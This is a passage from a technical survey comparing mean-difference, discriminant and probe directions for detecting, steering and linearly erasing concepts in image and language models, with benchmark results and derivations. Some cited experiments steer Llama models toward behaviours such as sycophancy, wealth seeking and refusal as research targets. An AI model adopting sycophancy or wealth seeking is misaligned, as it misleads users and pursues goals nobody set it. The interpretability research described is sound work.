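The benchmark by Zaigrajew and colleagues contains examples of both situations. They take the final representation from one of three image models, DINOv2, CLIP or SigLIP, and train a small classifier on it for some task. They then remove a concept by subtracting the representation's component along the concept direction v, which has length 1:

h − (v · h) v.

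Besides detection, they measure four other things:

- **Maximum similarity** is the highest cosine similarity between a concept's direction and that of any other concept in the dataset.
- **Cross-concept robustness** is the share of a direction's AUROC that remains after the removal of another concept, in the worst case.
- **Collateral damage** is the loss of task accuracy, in percentage points, when the removal is applied to images without the concept.
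- **Steering disparity** is the share of the accuracy lost to the concept that the removal fails to restore. If accuracy is 90% on clean images, 50% on watermarked ones and 80% after the removal, the disparity is 10/40, or 0.25.

The face experiments use CelebA, with 39 attributes as concepts and telling male from female faces as the task. The comparison sets are random faces without the attribute. The averages for DINOv2 are:

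| Direction | AUROC | Cross-concept robustness | Maximum similarity | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 15.3 |
| Support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| AurA | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

The mean difference for one facial attribute is often nearly parallel to the one for another, and removing it makes the network much worse at a different task. Confounding would explain both results. Many attributes in CelebA are much more common in one sex, so their mean differences share a component for sex. Removing that component removes information that the other task needs, and the task tested is especially sensitive to this loss.

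The low figures for the support vector machine are harder to interpret. Some attributes, such as lipstick and heavy makeup, may shift the activations in similar ways, so accurate directions for them would not be nearly perpendicular. A filter is oriented away from other sources of variation whether or not they are part of the concept. Collateral damage can also be low because the removal changed very little. CelebA has no second copy of each face without the attribute, so this test can't measure how much of the concept remained.

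AurA, another closed-form estimator, weights each coordinate by its own AUROC and ignores coordinates that are lower in the concept set. Its directions are as similar to one another as the mean differences are, but it caused much less damage. Using a closed-form estimator therefore doesn't necessarily cause such damage, and the maximum similarity between directions doesn't predict it alone.

The result was similar but milder for skin photographs from an earlier edition of ISIC. For four artefacts, the mean difference had a maximum similarity of 0.50 and collateral damage of 9.0 points, compared with 0.07 and 1.6 points for the support vector machine. The uncertainty is large because there were only four concepts.

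The ranking changes when Zaigrajew and colleagues create the concept themselves by adding watermarks, noise or blur to photographs. They estimate the directions from 500 pairs of altered and unaltered copies. The steering disparities below are for SigLIP, and lower values are better.

| Concept | Mean difference | Support vector machine | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, husky–cat pair | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
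| Watermark, church–goldfish pair | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Shot noise | 0.96 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Glass blur | 0.91 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The mean difference restored 81% to 89% of the accuracy lost to the watermarks, while the support vector machine restored only 31% to 61%. Collateral damage was at most 0.08 points for either method. In the church–goldfish case, the support vector machine was the better detector, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms) of 0.97 compared with 0.77 for the mean difference. LAT, which takes the first principal component of the paired differences, removed the watermarks best but detected them poorly, with F1 scores of 0.51 and 0.54. Its sign is arbitrary, but this doesn't affect removal because v and −v give the same result. For noise and blur, the mean difference and the support vector machine both detected the change perfectly, but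 none of the three directions restored more than a tenth of the lost accuracy.

Exact pairs may explain why the mean difference succeeds with watermarks, since everything except the watermark's average effect cancels. The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of exact pairing, because the face and watermark results also differ in the image model, the task and the measure of success.

### Balanced and paired examples

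An analyst can often remove a known confound by choosing suitable examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares methods for repairing image classifiers and recommends taking the examples with and without the concept from the same class. If most images with a timestamp show melanoma, a mean difference over all images combines the timestamp with melanoma. Comparing melanoma images with and without a timestamp removes the difference in class.

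The same approach works for moustaches in CelebA, where nearly everyone with a moustache is male. An analyst can compare men with moustaches to men without them. The dataset has too few examples to do the same for women, so the direction may not apply to them.

When the groups with and without makeup both have enough examples, one can calculate the mean difference within each group and average the results. This also helps when neither standard estimator works. Suppose makeup shifts the activations by (3, 4) instead of (0, 4), so that it overlaps with smiling, and nothing else changes. The mean difference is then (2.2, 1.6), 36 degrees from the smiling direction. The Fisher discriminant overcorrects and points along (3.75, −2), 28 degrees off in the other direction. The mean difference within each group is (1, 0), the smiling direction. This method requires labels for both makeup and smiling,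 and it can't correct for a confound that nobody has thought of.

Marks and Tegmark instead balance a confound by reversing it. In statements about cities, true statements also tend to be more probable, since "Paris" and "France" often appear together. The correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement is 0.85. When they add "not" to each statement, the correlation becomes −0.63, because "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but still contains the familiar pair. A direction estimated from both datasets should therefore contain much less of the association between the words. If the association shifted the activations in proportion to these correlations, its contribution to the averaged direction would fall from 0.85 to 0.11, but not to zero, because negation alone does not balance the examples perfectly.

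### Denoising with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders can clean up a direction without new examples. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) pass each activation through an already trained autoencoder, which converts it into a list of numbers called latents. They average each latent over each of the two sets, keep the k latents whose averages differ most, and set the rest to zero. They then convert the list back into an activation and add back the part of the original that the autoencoder could not reproduce. They calculate the direction from these cleaned activations, either as a mean difference or by training a linear probe.

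For the mean difference, the effect of these steps is simple. Converting latents back is a linear operation, so the cleaned direction is

m′ = m − Σ Δⱼ dⱼ,

where the sum runs over the discarded latents, Δⱼ is the difference in latent j's average between the sets, and dⱼ is the direction that the autoencoder assigns to it. The method deletes many small differences, most of which may be due to chance. It keeps a confound such as makeup, whose latent differs strongly between the sets. Denoising can therefore reduce sampling error, but it is no substitute for balanced examples.

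Zhao and colleagues tested denoising by steering Llama-3.1-8B towards six behaviours, with 50 prompts for each. The success rate is the increase in the share of answers that show the desired behaviour. With the best of four values of k for each behaviour, denoising raised the success rate of the mean difference for five of the six, for example from 16% to 26% for sycophancy. But choosing the best of four results favours denoising, and a single prompt changes the rate by two percentage points. At a fixed k, the average success rate over the six behaviours rose from 20% to between 22% and 23% for three values of k and fell to 19% for the fourth. For linear probes, denoising lowered the average at every k, from 17% to between 12% and 16%.

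The benchmark by Zaigrajew and colleagues shows why the selection of latents matters. When they calculated the mean difference over all the latents and decoded it, the result on CelebA was about the same as without the autoencoder, with a maximum similarity of 0.84 and collateral damage of 16.2 points. This is expected because decoding is linear, so decoding an average gives the average of the decoded values. For the two watermark pairs, the steering disparity rose from 0.11 to 0.24 and from 0.19 to 0.56. Using logistic regression to select and weight 16 latents reduced the damage on CelebA to 0.42 points, but this requires training a classifier as well as an autoencoder.

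## Which direction detects a concept best in language models, and which steers best?

When Sadeghi and Becker compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models, the best direction for steering was always closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was. Other studies disagree about how well the mean difference detects a concept and whether it steers better than a trained classifier's direction. Much of the disagreement probably comes from which examples they used and how strongly they steered the model.

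### Choosing a token and a layer

A language model produces a separate activation for every token at every layer, so an analyst has to choose a token and a layer before computing a direction. Most studies use the residual stream, a running total to which each part of the network adds its output. Im and Li (2025) compared steering at four places within a layer in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, and the residual stream usually worked best.

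The last token is a common choice because these models process text from left to right, so only the last activation can reflect the whole text. Sadeghi and Becker tested two alternatives. Scoring every token along the same direction and keeping the highest score lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10 for both concepts in all three models. Averaging the activations of the relevant tokens before computing the direction made less difference. Results were slightly worse for truthfulness and slightly better for sentiment, perhaps because sentiment is expressed throughout a review.

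The choice of layer can matter more for steering than for detection. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the best AUROC for truthfulness was 0.96 at layer 14 of 32 and 0.94 at layer 28, but the effect of steering with the mean difference fell to about a thirtieth of its layer-14 value. The later layer still contains information about truth, but the model's answer may already be determined by then. For sentiment, however, the steering effect grew by a third between those layers.

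### Five hundred concepts in AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2, at two layers each. For each concept, a larger language model wrote 72 responses that express it. The comparison set was 72 ordinary responses from the model under study. The test set also included harder negatives, in which a word related to the concept appears in another sense.

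For steering, they added each direction to the activations while the model answered everyday instructions. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero gives 0. For each method and concept, they used half of the instructions to pick the best of 14 strengths and the other half to score it. The table shows averages over the four combinations of model and layer.

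| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Trained linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| First principal component of the concept set | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the trained probe detected the concepts equally well. The task may be too easy to tell them apart, because a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914. As the algebra of paired differences suggested, the principal component did badly because the program first subtracts the average of the concept set, which removes the shift between the two sets.

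In steering, the mean difference scored more than twice as high as the probe, but the comparison may have favored the mean difference. Wu and colleagues set the size of each push by multiplying one of the 14 factors by the direction's largest score on the test texts. A trained probe tends to avoid directions in which activations vary widely, so its largest score may be small, and the same factors would then push the model less. Choosing the best factor corrects for this only if the list includes large enough factors.

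Two other results show that detection accuracy is a poor guide to steering. Sparse autoencoders provide thousands of directions, and Wu and colleagues chose one for each concept by its text description, then chose again by AUROC on the training examples. Choosing by AUROC raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but lowered the steering score slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. ReFT-r1 learns a single vector by training it both to detect the concept and to make the model produce texts containing it. This vector detected about as well as the mean difference and scored more than twice as high in steering, so one vector can do both if it is trained for both. Asking for the concept in a prompt still steered the model much better than any of these vectors.

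### The argument for the mean difference

Im and Li offer a theoretical reason to steer with the mean difference. Take pairs of texts, one that shows the desired behaviour and one that does not, and let δ be the difference between their activations. If steering should move the second activation to the first, a natural goal is to find the vector v with the smallest average squared error, E‖δ − v‖². With m for the average of δ,

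E‖δ − v‖² = E‖δ − m‖² + ‖m − v‖².

Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = m. The mean difference is therefore the best vector for this goal, in both length and direction.

The algebra needs few assumptions about the data. Measuring distance with (δ − v)ᵀA(δ − v) instead of squared length gives the same answer for any positive definite matrix A. The goal itself is doubtful because it measures closeness between activations instead of a change in behaviour. If the output responds to only part of the shift from one activation to the other, a vector containing just that part would change the behaviour equally well and might disturb the model less. The goal also assumes that every input lacks the behaviour and needs the same shift.

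Im and Li tested the argument on seven behaviours, including refusal and wealth seeking, in Llama-7B-Chat. On multiple-choice questions, the average probability of the desired answer was 71% with the mean difference, 56% with a trained classifier's vector and 53% with the first principal component of the paired differences. The mean difference gave the highest probability for all seven behaviours.

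The results were less one-sided when the model wrote its own answers. Im and Li had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10, then compared the ratings after adding each vector with those after subtracting it. The mean difference had the larger effect for four behaviours and the classifier for three. The classifier had the larger average effect across all seven, at 1.65 points compared with 1.09. Most of this difference came from corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, where the classifier's effect was 7.6 points compared with 2.3.

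Differences in vector length may explain part of the multiple-choice result. For corrigibility, Im and Li found that the classifier's vector and the mean difference pointed in similar directions, but the classifier's vector was much shorter. They chose each vector's multiplier from a list that stopped at 3, so a vector with a good direction could still perform worse because it was too short. On questions that the model already answered as desired, the mean difference lowered the probability of the desired answer for every behaviour, while the classifier's vector raised it, which is consistent with a difference in steering strength.

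### Why unequal side effects mislead

Strong steering changes more than the target behaviour. Suppose direction A changes a behaviour by 2 units for each unit of strength s, with a side effect of 0.04 × s² on unrelated text. Direction B changes the behaviour by 1 unit for each unit of strength, with a side effect of 0.0025 × s². At equal strength, A changes the behaviour twice as much as B. But if the side effect may not exceed 0.01, the maximum strength is 0.5 for A and 2 for B. At those strengths, A changes the behaviour by 1 unit and B changes it by 2, so B steers twice as much within the same limit.

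Wu and colleagues choose the best strength for each method, which partly deals with this problem because their judge marks down irrelevant or garbled answers. The resulting scores measure how good the steered text can get within the strengths tested. They do not isolate the effect of the direction, since each method may disturb the model by a different amount.

Sadeghi and Becker compare the steering effects of all directions at the same level of side effect. They measure the side effect by running the model on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, with and without the push, and averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities, which is zero if the push doesn't change them. They try six strengths for each direction and interpolate to find its steering effect at a fixed divergence. This divergence is between 0.001 and 0.003 nats, depending on the model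 and concept, so the push is gentle. Two directions with equal side effects on Wikipedia sentences may still disrupt the task itself to different degrees.

A short calculation shows that no estimator wins this comparison automatically. For a small push v, the side effect is approximately vᵀHv, where the matrix H describes how strongly the model's neutral predictions respond to each direction. If the behaviour changes by g · v, the largest change for a given side effect comes from

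v = H⁻¹g, up to scale,

by the same argument that produced the Fisher discriminant. Neither g nor H enters the formula for the mean difference or for the within-class covariance. Which direction steers best is therefore a question for experiments.

### From the discriminant to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker test instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For each model and concept, they compute the mean difference and 13 regularised discriminants, with λ between 0.001τ and 1,000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per dimension. The discriminants approach the mean difference as λ grows.

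The truthfulness experiment uses the questions in TruthfulQA, each followed by a true or a false answer. The directions are estimated from 2,944 answers, and detection is measured on 2,938 others. The steering effect is the change in the gap between the log-likelihood of the true answer and that of the most likely false one. The sentiment experiment uses 2,000 Yelp reviews. Its steering prompt is the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the steering effect is the change in the log odds of a positive word, such as "great", over a negative one.

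Detection worked best near λ = τ, in the middle of the range, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ, nearer the mean difference, in all six combinations of model and concept. The last two columns of the table give steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. The first number comes from the main experiment and the second from a control experiment with matched texts.

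| Concept and model | Best AUROC | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect of the best direction, on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.960 | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21, 0.29 | 1.01, 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25, 0.19 | 1.10, 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64, 1.30 | 1.07, 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76, 0.22 | 1.31, 1.03 |
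| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79, 0.34 | 1.56, 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00, 0.54 | 1.27, 0.99 |

The detection results look very different from those in AxBench, where the mean difference matched the trained probe. The two experiments test different kinds of concepts. A text about the Golden Gate Bridge shares fewer words with an ordinary answer, which probably shifts the average activation a lot. True and false answers to the same question share most of their words, so the shift is probably small compared with other variation in the activations. When the shift is small, correcting for that variation matters much more.

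In most of the truthfulness tests, the best detector was a weak steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker explain most of this result with a simple model in which only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference changes the behaviour. Directions at the discriminant end of the range had a cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. With the side effect held fixed, they could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as the mean difference, which is too little to make up for the angle. The simple model's predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or higher in each of the six cases. The result is also what one would expect if the discriminant is a filter and the mean difference is a pattern.

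For sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, some intermediate directions steered better than the model predicts, so part of the push at right angles to the mean difference must also have helped. To check that such gains were not due to chance, Sadeghi and Becker chose the best λ on one set of reviews and measured its effect on another. The chosen directions steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference did.

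Most of this advantage depended on a mismatch between the texts used to estimate the directions and the steering prompts. In the main experiment, the directions came from the first 120 words of each review, whereas the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the added phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker estimated the directions from the steering prompts, the advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ also steered much more weakly. A mean difference from long reviews may include features that are irrelevant at the end of a short prompt, and a moderate correction for spread would reduce them. The simplest remedy is to estimate the direction from texts similar to the steering prompts.

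The ratio of 1.87 in the matched truthfulness result for Gemma mainly reflects a weaker baseline, because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the effect of the mean difference from 0.56 to 0.19.

The separation between the best directions for detection and steering was much more robust than the size of any gain. It held in all six cases with matched texts. It also held when Sadeghi and Becker rotated the activations towards a direction instead of adding the direction, in the four cases where this produced a large enough side effect. They also repeated the main experiment at ten depths in each model, with fewer values of λ. The range of best directions for steering lay further towards the mean difference than the range for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although the two ranges overlapped in four of them. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of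 LLaMA, where adding the mean difference slightly lowered the model's preference for true answers. The best steering direction stayed at 3τ or above in every case when the permitted side effect was set anywhere between a quarter and four times its original value.

Sadeghi and Becker computed all of these directions from formulas and did not test trained probes. Their results do apply to ridge regression with an offset, which gives the same family of directions. The maximum-margin direction, which a weakly penalised logistic probe approaches on separable data, could steer better or worse than any of the 14 they tried. The experiment also uses only one truthfulness dataset, so it does not show whether these directions would work on other kinds of statement.

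### Moving directions between models

The two tasks also differed when Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions from one model to another. They ran both models on 12,800 neutral texts and used ridge regression to fit a linear map M from the activations of model A to those of model B, and a second map R from B back to A. A steering direction v is a displacement, so it becomes Mv in model B. A probe w is a rule for scoring activations. To apply it in model B, one maps B's activation back to A and scores it there:

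w · (Ra) = (Rᵀw) · a,

so the probe becomes Rᵀw. Offsets in the maps do not affect either direction.

Transfer between models preserved detection better than steering in 11 of 12 cases, which covered six ordered pairs of models and two concepts. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own probe's AUROC gain over 0.5, while the transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean difference.

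AUROC cannot exceed 1, so it can understate how much separation a probe has lost. The transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of their separation, measured as the gap between the two sets of scores in standard deviations. This was still more than the share of the steering effect that was kept in 9 of the 12 cases. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the loss in steering. The 12 cases are not independent because they involve only three models, and nine were inconclusive by the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

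### Tuning a trained probe

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a trained probe intended for steering. The probe is a penalised logistic regression, and they chose the penalty strength separately for each model, layer and concept by testing several values on held-out examples. They compared the probe with other estimators on six language models (3 to 70 billion parameters) and six datasets.

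| Estimator | Accuracy, average over layers | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, tuned penalty | 81.9% | 86.6% |
| Logistic regression, fixed penalty | 78.3% | 83.6% |
| Mean difference, midpoint threshold | 74.7% | 82.7% |

At the best layer, logistic regression scored three percentage points higher with a tuned penalty than with a fixed one. The mean difference scored less than one point below logistic regression with a fixed penalty. Some of the mean difference's shortfall could come from its threshold, which does not adapt to the spread of the scores. When Gao and colleagues repeatedly removed 20% of the examples, tuning made the logistic regression direction more stable on average, but the mean difference was even more stable and much faster to compute.

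Gao and colleagues' main steering test cannot show which direction controls the model best, because it counts a push as successful if the probe itself then assigns the activation a probability of at least 0.9999, or at most 0.0001 when the aim is to remove the concept. Adding s units of the probe's own direction raises its score by s times the length of its weight vector, so some value of s always reaches the target. They calculate that value from the score and report a success rate of 100% in all eight settings. The median pushes were between 3.6 and 12.4, but the largest was 249. In another test, a language model judged text generated from 300 combinations of movie prompts and random seeds. Text steered with the tuned probe expressed the target sentiment more strongly than text steered with a method that represents a concept as a distribution of directions, but the test did not include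 the mean difference.

The tuning rule selects the penalty that gives the best detection, but Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that steering needs a stronger one. Even a very strong penalty would not fully turn this probe into the mean difference, because Gao and colleagues divide each coordinate j of the activations by its standard deviation sⱼ before fitting. With such a penalty, the weights are proportional to mⱼ/sⱼ, where mⱼ is the mean difference in coordinate j. Converting them to the original coordinates requires dividing by sⱼ again, which gives mⱼ/sⱼ². This is close to the discriminant that keeps only the diagonal of the covariance, and it matches the mean difference only if the relevant coordinates have equal variance.

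### Detection without control

The mean difference can also detect a concept perfectly and steer the model the wrong way. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B about 50 real and 50 invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model made up answers to most of the questions about the invented ones. The mean difference between the two kinds of question separated them with an AUROC of 1, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often and make up more answers.

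A second direction, built to produce refusals, comes from the model's output weights, which hold one vector for each token. It is the average vector for words that begin a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", minus the average for words that begin an ordinary answer. This direction had a cosine similarity of −0.06 with the mean difference and 0.12, or about 83 degrees, with a detection direction built from output weights in the same way. Similar pairs in three other models had cosines between 0.13 and 0.20.

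The examples may explain the failure, because they did not contrast refusing with answering. Every question in one set was about something invented and every question in the other was about something real, so the mean difference captures how the model represents unfamiliar names. Sadeghi and Becker estimated a direction for "unknown" from questions about obscure facts, comparing those the model never answered correctly in six attempts with the rest. For most of the questions it never answered correctly, the model had said that it did not know. Adding this mean difference raised abstention on the model's uncertain errors by 18 to 44 percentage points, but on its confident errors by only 2 to 5. The two studies used different models and questions, but together they suggest choosing examples that differ in the behaviour one wants to change. The separation between detection and steering was also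 weaker for this third concept, because in Qwen and Gemma the best probe increased abstention about as much as the mean difference did.

Galeone and colleagues tried to repair their detection direction, which was derived from the output weights, by rotating it 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible but false premises. The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. It is unclear whether the rotation itself helped, because they did not test the unrotated direction on these questions. In their earlier trial with 20 invented things, the unrotated direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one produced 18.

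### Directions from nonlinear predictors

*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà et al., 2025) derives a concept direction from a nonlinear predictor. The method first fits a kernel machine, which predicts an activation's label from its distances to the training activations. It then computes the gradient of the prediction at each training activation, multiplies each gradient by its own transpose to form a d × d matrix, and averages the matrices. Next, it refits the predictor with distances that give more weight to the directions that most affected the prediction, and repeats these steps several times. The concept direction is the top eigenvector of the final matrix.

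For a linear predictor, the gradient is the weight vector w at every input, so the average matrix is wwᵀ and its top eigenvector is w. The method therefore extends ordinary regression, and its direction differs from a regression direction only to the extent that the predictor's gradient varies across inputs.

The nonlinear predictor did not consistently detect concepts better than linear methods. On four hallucination tests with Llama-3.1-8B, each using the best single layer, it was more accurate than both linear and logistic regression on three and less accurate than both on the fourth. In a comparison by Gao and colleagues, a later version of the method scored 86.4% at the best layer, about the same as their tuned probe at 86.6%. Beaglehole and colleagues often improved detection more by combining the scores of all layers than by using the nonlinear predictor, and combining layers also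 works with linear predictors.

The steering experiments produced a ranking that conflicts with AxBench's. They added directions at every layer to make Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, and GPT-4o rated the results. The nonlinear method did best overall, and linear and logistic regression also beat the mean difference. The first principal component produced no valid programs. In translating sentences into Mandarin, German or Spanish, all the methods scored about the same.

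Beaglehole and colleagues did not hold the side effect constant, so the JavaScript result could reflect the size of the pushes as well as their direction. They also pushed at multiple layers, so each layer after the first received an activation that earlier pushes had already changed, while AxBench and Sadeghi and Becker's experiments pushed at a single layer. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the mean difference always steers best. An analyst trying to change a particular behaviour can compare the mean difference with a regression direction on that behaviour, after scaling both pushes to have the same side effect on neutral text.

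## Why does erasing a concept depend on the mean difference?

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that an edit prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept if and only if it makes the average activations of the two sets equal. Linear erasure therefore always requires removing the mean difference, even though experimental results differ on which direction is best for detection or steering.

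### The equal-means theorem

The theorem compares a linear score, w · a + b, with a constant score that ignores the activation. A concept is linearly erased if, for every convex loss, no w and b give a lower average loss than the best constant. Convex losses, whose curves never bend downwards, include the hinge, logistic and squared losses. A binary concept is linearly erased exactly when μ_c = μ_r.

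If the two sets have equal means, every linear score has the same average in both. Within each set, the average of a convex loss is at least as large as the loss at the average score (Jensen's inequality). Replacing every score with this common average therefore cannot raise the loss, so a constant score does at least as well as any linear classifier.

If the means differ, it is enough to find one loss for which some classifier beats the best constant prediction. With the logistic loss, the best constant prediction gives every example the probability n_c/n. Moving w from zero to εm, for a small positive ε, changes the loss by about −εq‖m‖², where q = n_c n_r / n² as before. This change is negative because m is not zero, so the classifier with w = εm beats the constant.

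The theorem concerns loss, not accuracy or ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that some linear scores can still rank examples better than chance when the means are equal. Suppose three concept examples score 1, 1 and −2, and three comparison examples all score 0. Both groups average 0, but a threshold of 0.5 classifies five of the six examples correctly. Logistic regression would not find that threshold, because its best weight for these examples is zero.

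### Why earlier methods repeated the removal

Removing a classifier's direction w, scaled to length 1, changes each activation a to a − (w · a)w. The difference between the means, m, becomes m − (w · m)w, which is zero only if w is parallel to m. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, the mean difference is (1, 0) and the Fisher discriminant is (1, −0.8). Removing the discriminant, which is the best detector, leaves a gap of 0.62 between the means, and a second classifier can still reach an AUROC of 0.63. Removing the mean difference leaves no gap and lowers the AUROC to 0.5, which is chance.

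To deal with this problem, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection in *Null It Out*. The method trains a linear classifier, removes its direction from the data, and repeats this on what remains until no classifier does better than guessing. They used it to remove gender from GloVe word vectors. After 35 rounds, a support vector machine's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words had fallen from 100% to 49%.

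In the same task, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that one projection along the mean difference was enough, while the iterative method needed 10 to 15. The paper attributes this gap to the support vector machine's reliance on support vectors, because the examples it ignores still affect what the next classifier can learn. The mean uses every example, including outliers. In the six-example case, the single score of −2 hides that the other concept examples all score above the comparison set. A multidimensional median would resist such outliers, but it takes a lot of computation in many dimensions.

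### The edit that changes activations least

Many linear edits equalise the means, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least. Write the edit as r(a) = a − D(a − μ), where D is a d × d matrix and μ is the average over both sets. The means become equal if Dm = m. The average squared change is the sum, over the rows of D, of dⱼᵀ C_total dⱼ, where dⱼ is row j and C_total is the total covariance. Each row therefore has to satisfy dⱼ · m = mⱼ with as little variance as possible. This is Fisher's problem again, so every row points along C_total⁻¹m, and the edit is

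r(a) = a − [w · (a − μ) / (w · m)] m, where w = C_total⁻¹ m.

The vector w points in the same direction as the Fisher discriminant, so LEACE uses a filter to measure how much of the concept an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along the pattern.

Belrose and colleagues express the same edit through whitening, a rescaling that gives the activations equal variance in all directions. The edit multiplies a − μ by C_total^(−1/2), projects out the mean difference in the new coordinates, and reverses the rescaling. If C_total has no inverse, they use the pseudoinverse. This discards none of the mean difference because the total covariance includes the gap between the means, whereas the pseudoinverse of the within-class covariance can discard part of that difference.

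In the correlated example, the second coordinate again responds only to contrast. Suppose a photograph is 2 above average in the first coordinate and 1 above average in the second. Plain projection along the mean difference sets the first deviation to zero, giving (0, 1). LEACE sets it to 0.8 times the second deviation, giving (0.8, 1), which keeps the part of the first coordinate that contrast predicts. Both edits equalise the means, but with sets of equal size the average squared change is 1.25 for plain projection and 0.61 for LEACE. The two edits are the same if m is an eigenvector of the covariance.

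### When whitening matters

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that whitening doesn't change the predictions of a linear classifier retrained on the edited activations without a penalty. The edits with and without whitening remove the same direction, so an invertible linear map turns one result into the other. In the example, both keep exactly the information in the second coordinate. Whitening matters when the retraining uses a penalty or when the rest of the network stays frozen, as it usually does in a language model.

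Holstege and colleagues tested frozen Llama models, editing the last layer to remove stereotypes about professions, such as the association of plumbers with men. The edits were meant to preserve factual gender, as in "waitress". Each profession has a stereotype score and a factual score, and the researchers estimated how much a one-point rise in each multiplies the odds of "he" over "she". Every edit reduced the stereotype multiplier from between 3.6 and 4.0 to between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means no effect. The factual multipliers differed much more:

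| Model | Unedited | Plain projection | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLICE, the paper's own edit, removes the same direction as the other two edits but also preserves the covariance between the activations and the factual score. In the Llama 2 models, it overshot and made factual gender count for more than it did originally.

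In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) compared the edits in BERT. They removed a grammatical property and measured how well the model still predicted words. If the model uses the property, removing it should lower accuracy more than removing the same number of random directions. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after each edit, with the random control in brackets. The unedited model scored 94%.

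| Property removed | Iterative removal | Plain projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 9% (5%) | 79% (94%) | 87% (94%) |
| Fine part of speech | 15% (5%) | 65% (94%) | 71% (94%) |
| Coarse part of speech | 73% (90%) | 87% (94%) | 90% (94%) |

The iterative method removed 779, 765 and 240 directions for the three properties, while plain projection and LEACE removed 41, 45 and 12, one for each class. BERT's base version has only 768 dimensions, so removing 779 or 765 directions leaves little of the activation, whichever directions they are. Only plain projection and LEACE did more harm than their random controls for all three properties. They made the properties about equally hard to read, but LEACE reduced word prediction less, as expected from its smaller edit.

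### Belrose's worst-case argument

In a blog post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, Belrose extends this reasoning from erasing a direction to adding one. The argument addresses uncertainty about which concept the model uses. For example, labels for truth may contain human misconceptions, and the model may rely on something that only correlates with those labels. Belrose supposes that the model detects its own version of the concept with a linear score β · a + α, where β is unknown. Belrose assumes only that this score predicts the analyst's labels with a lower loss than the best constant.

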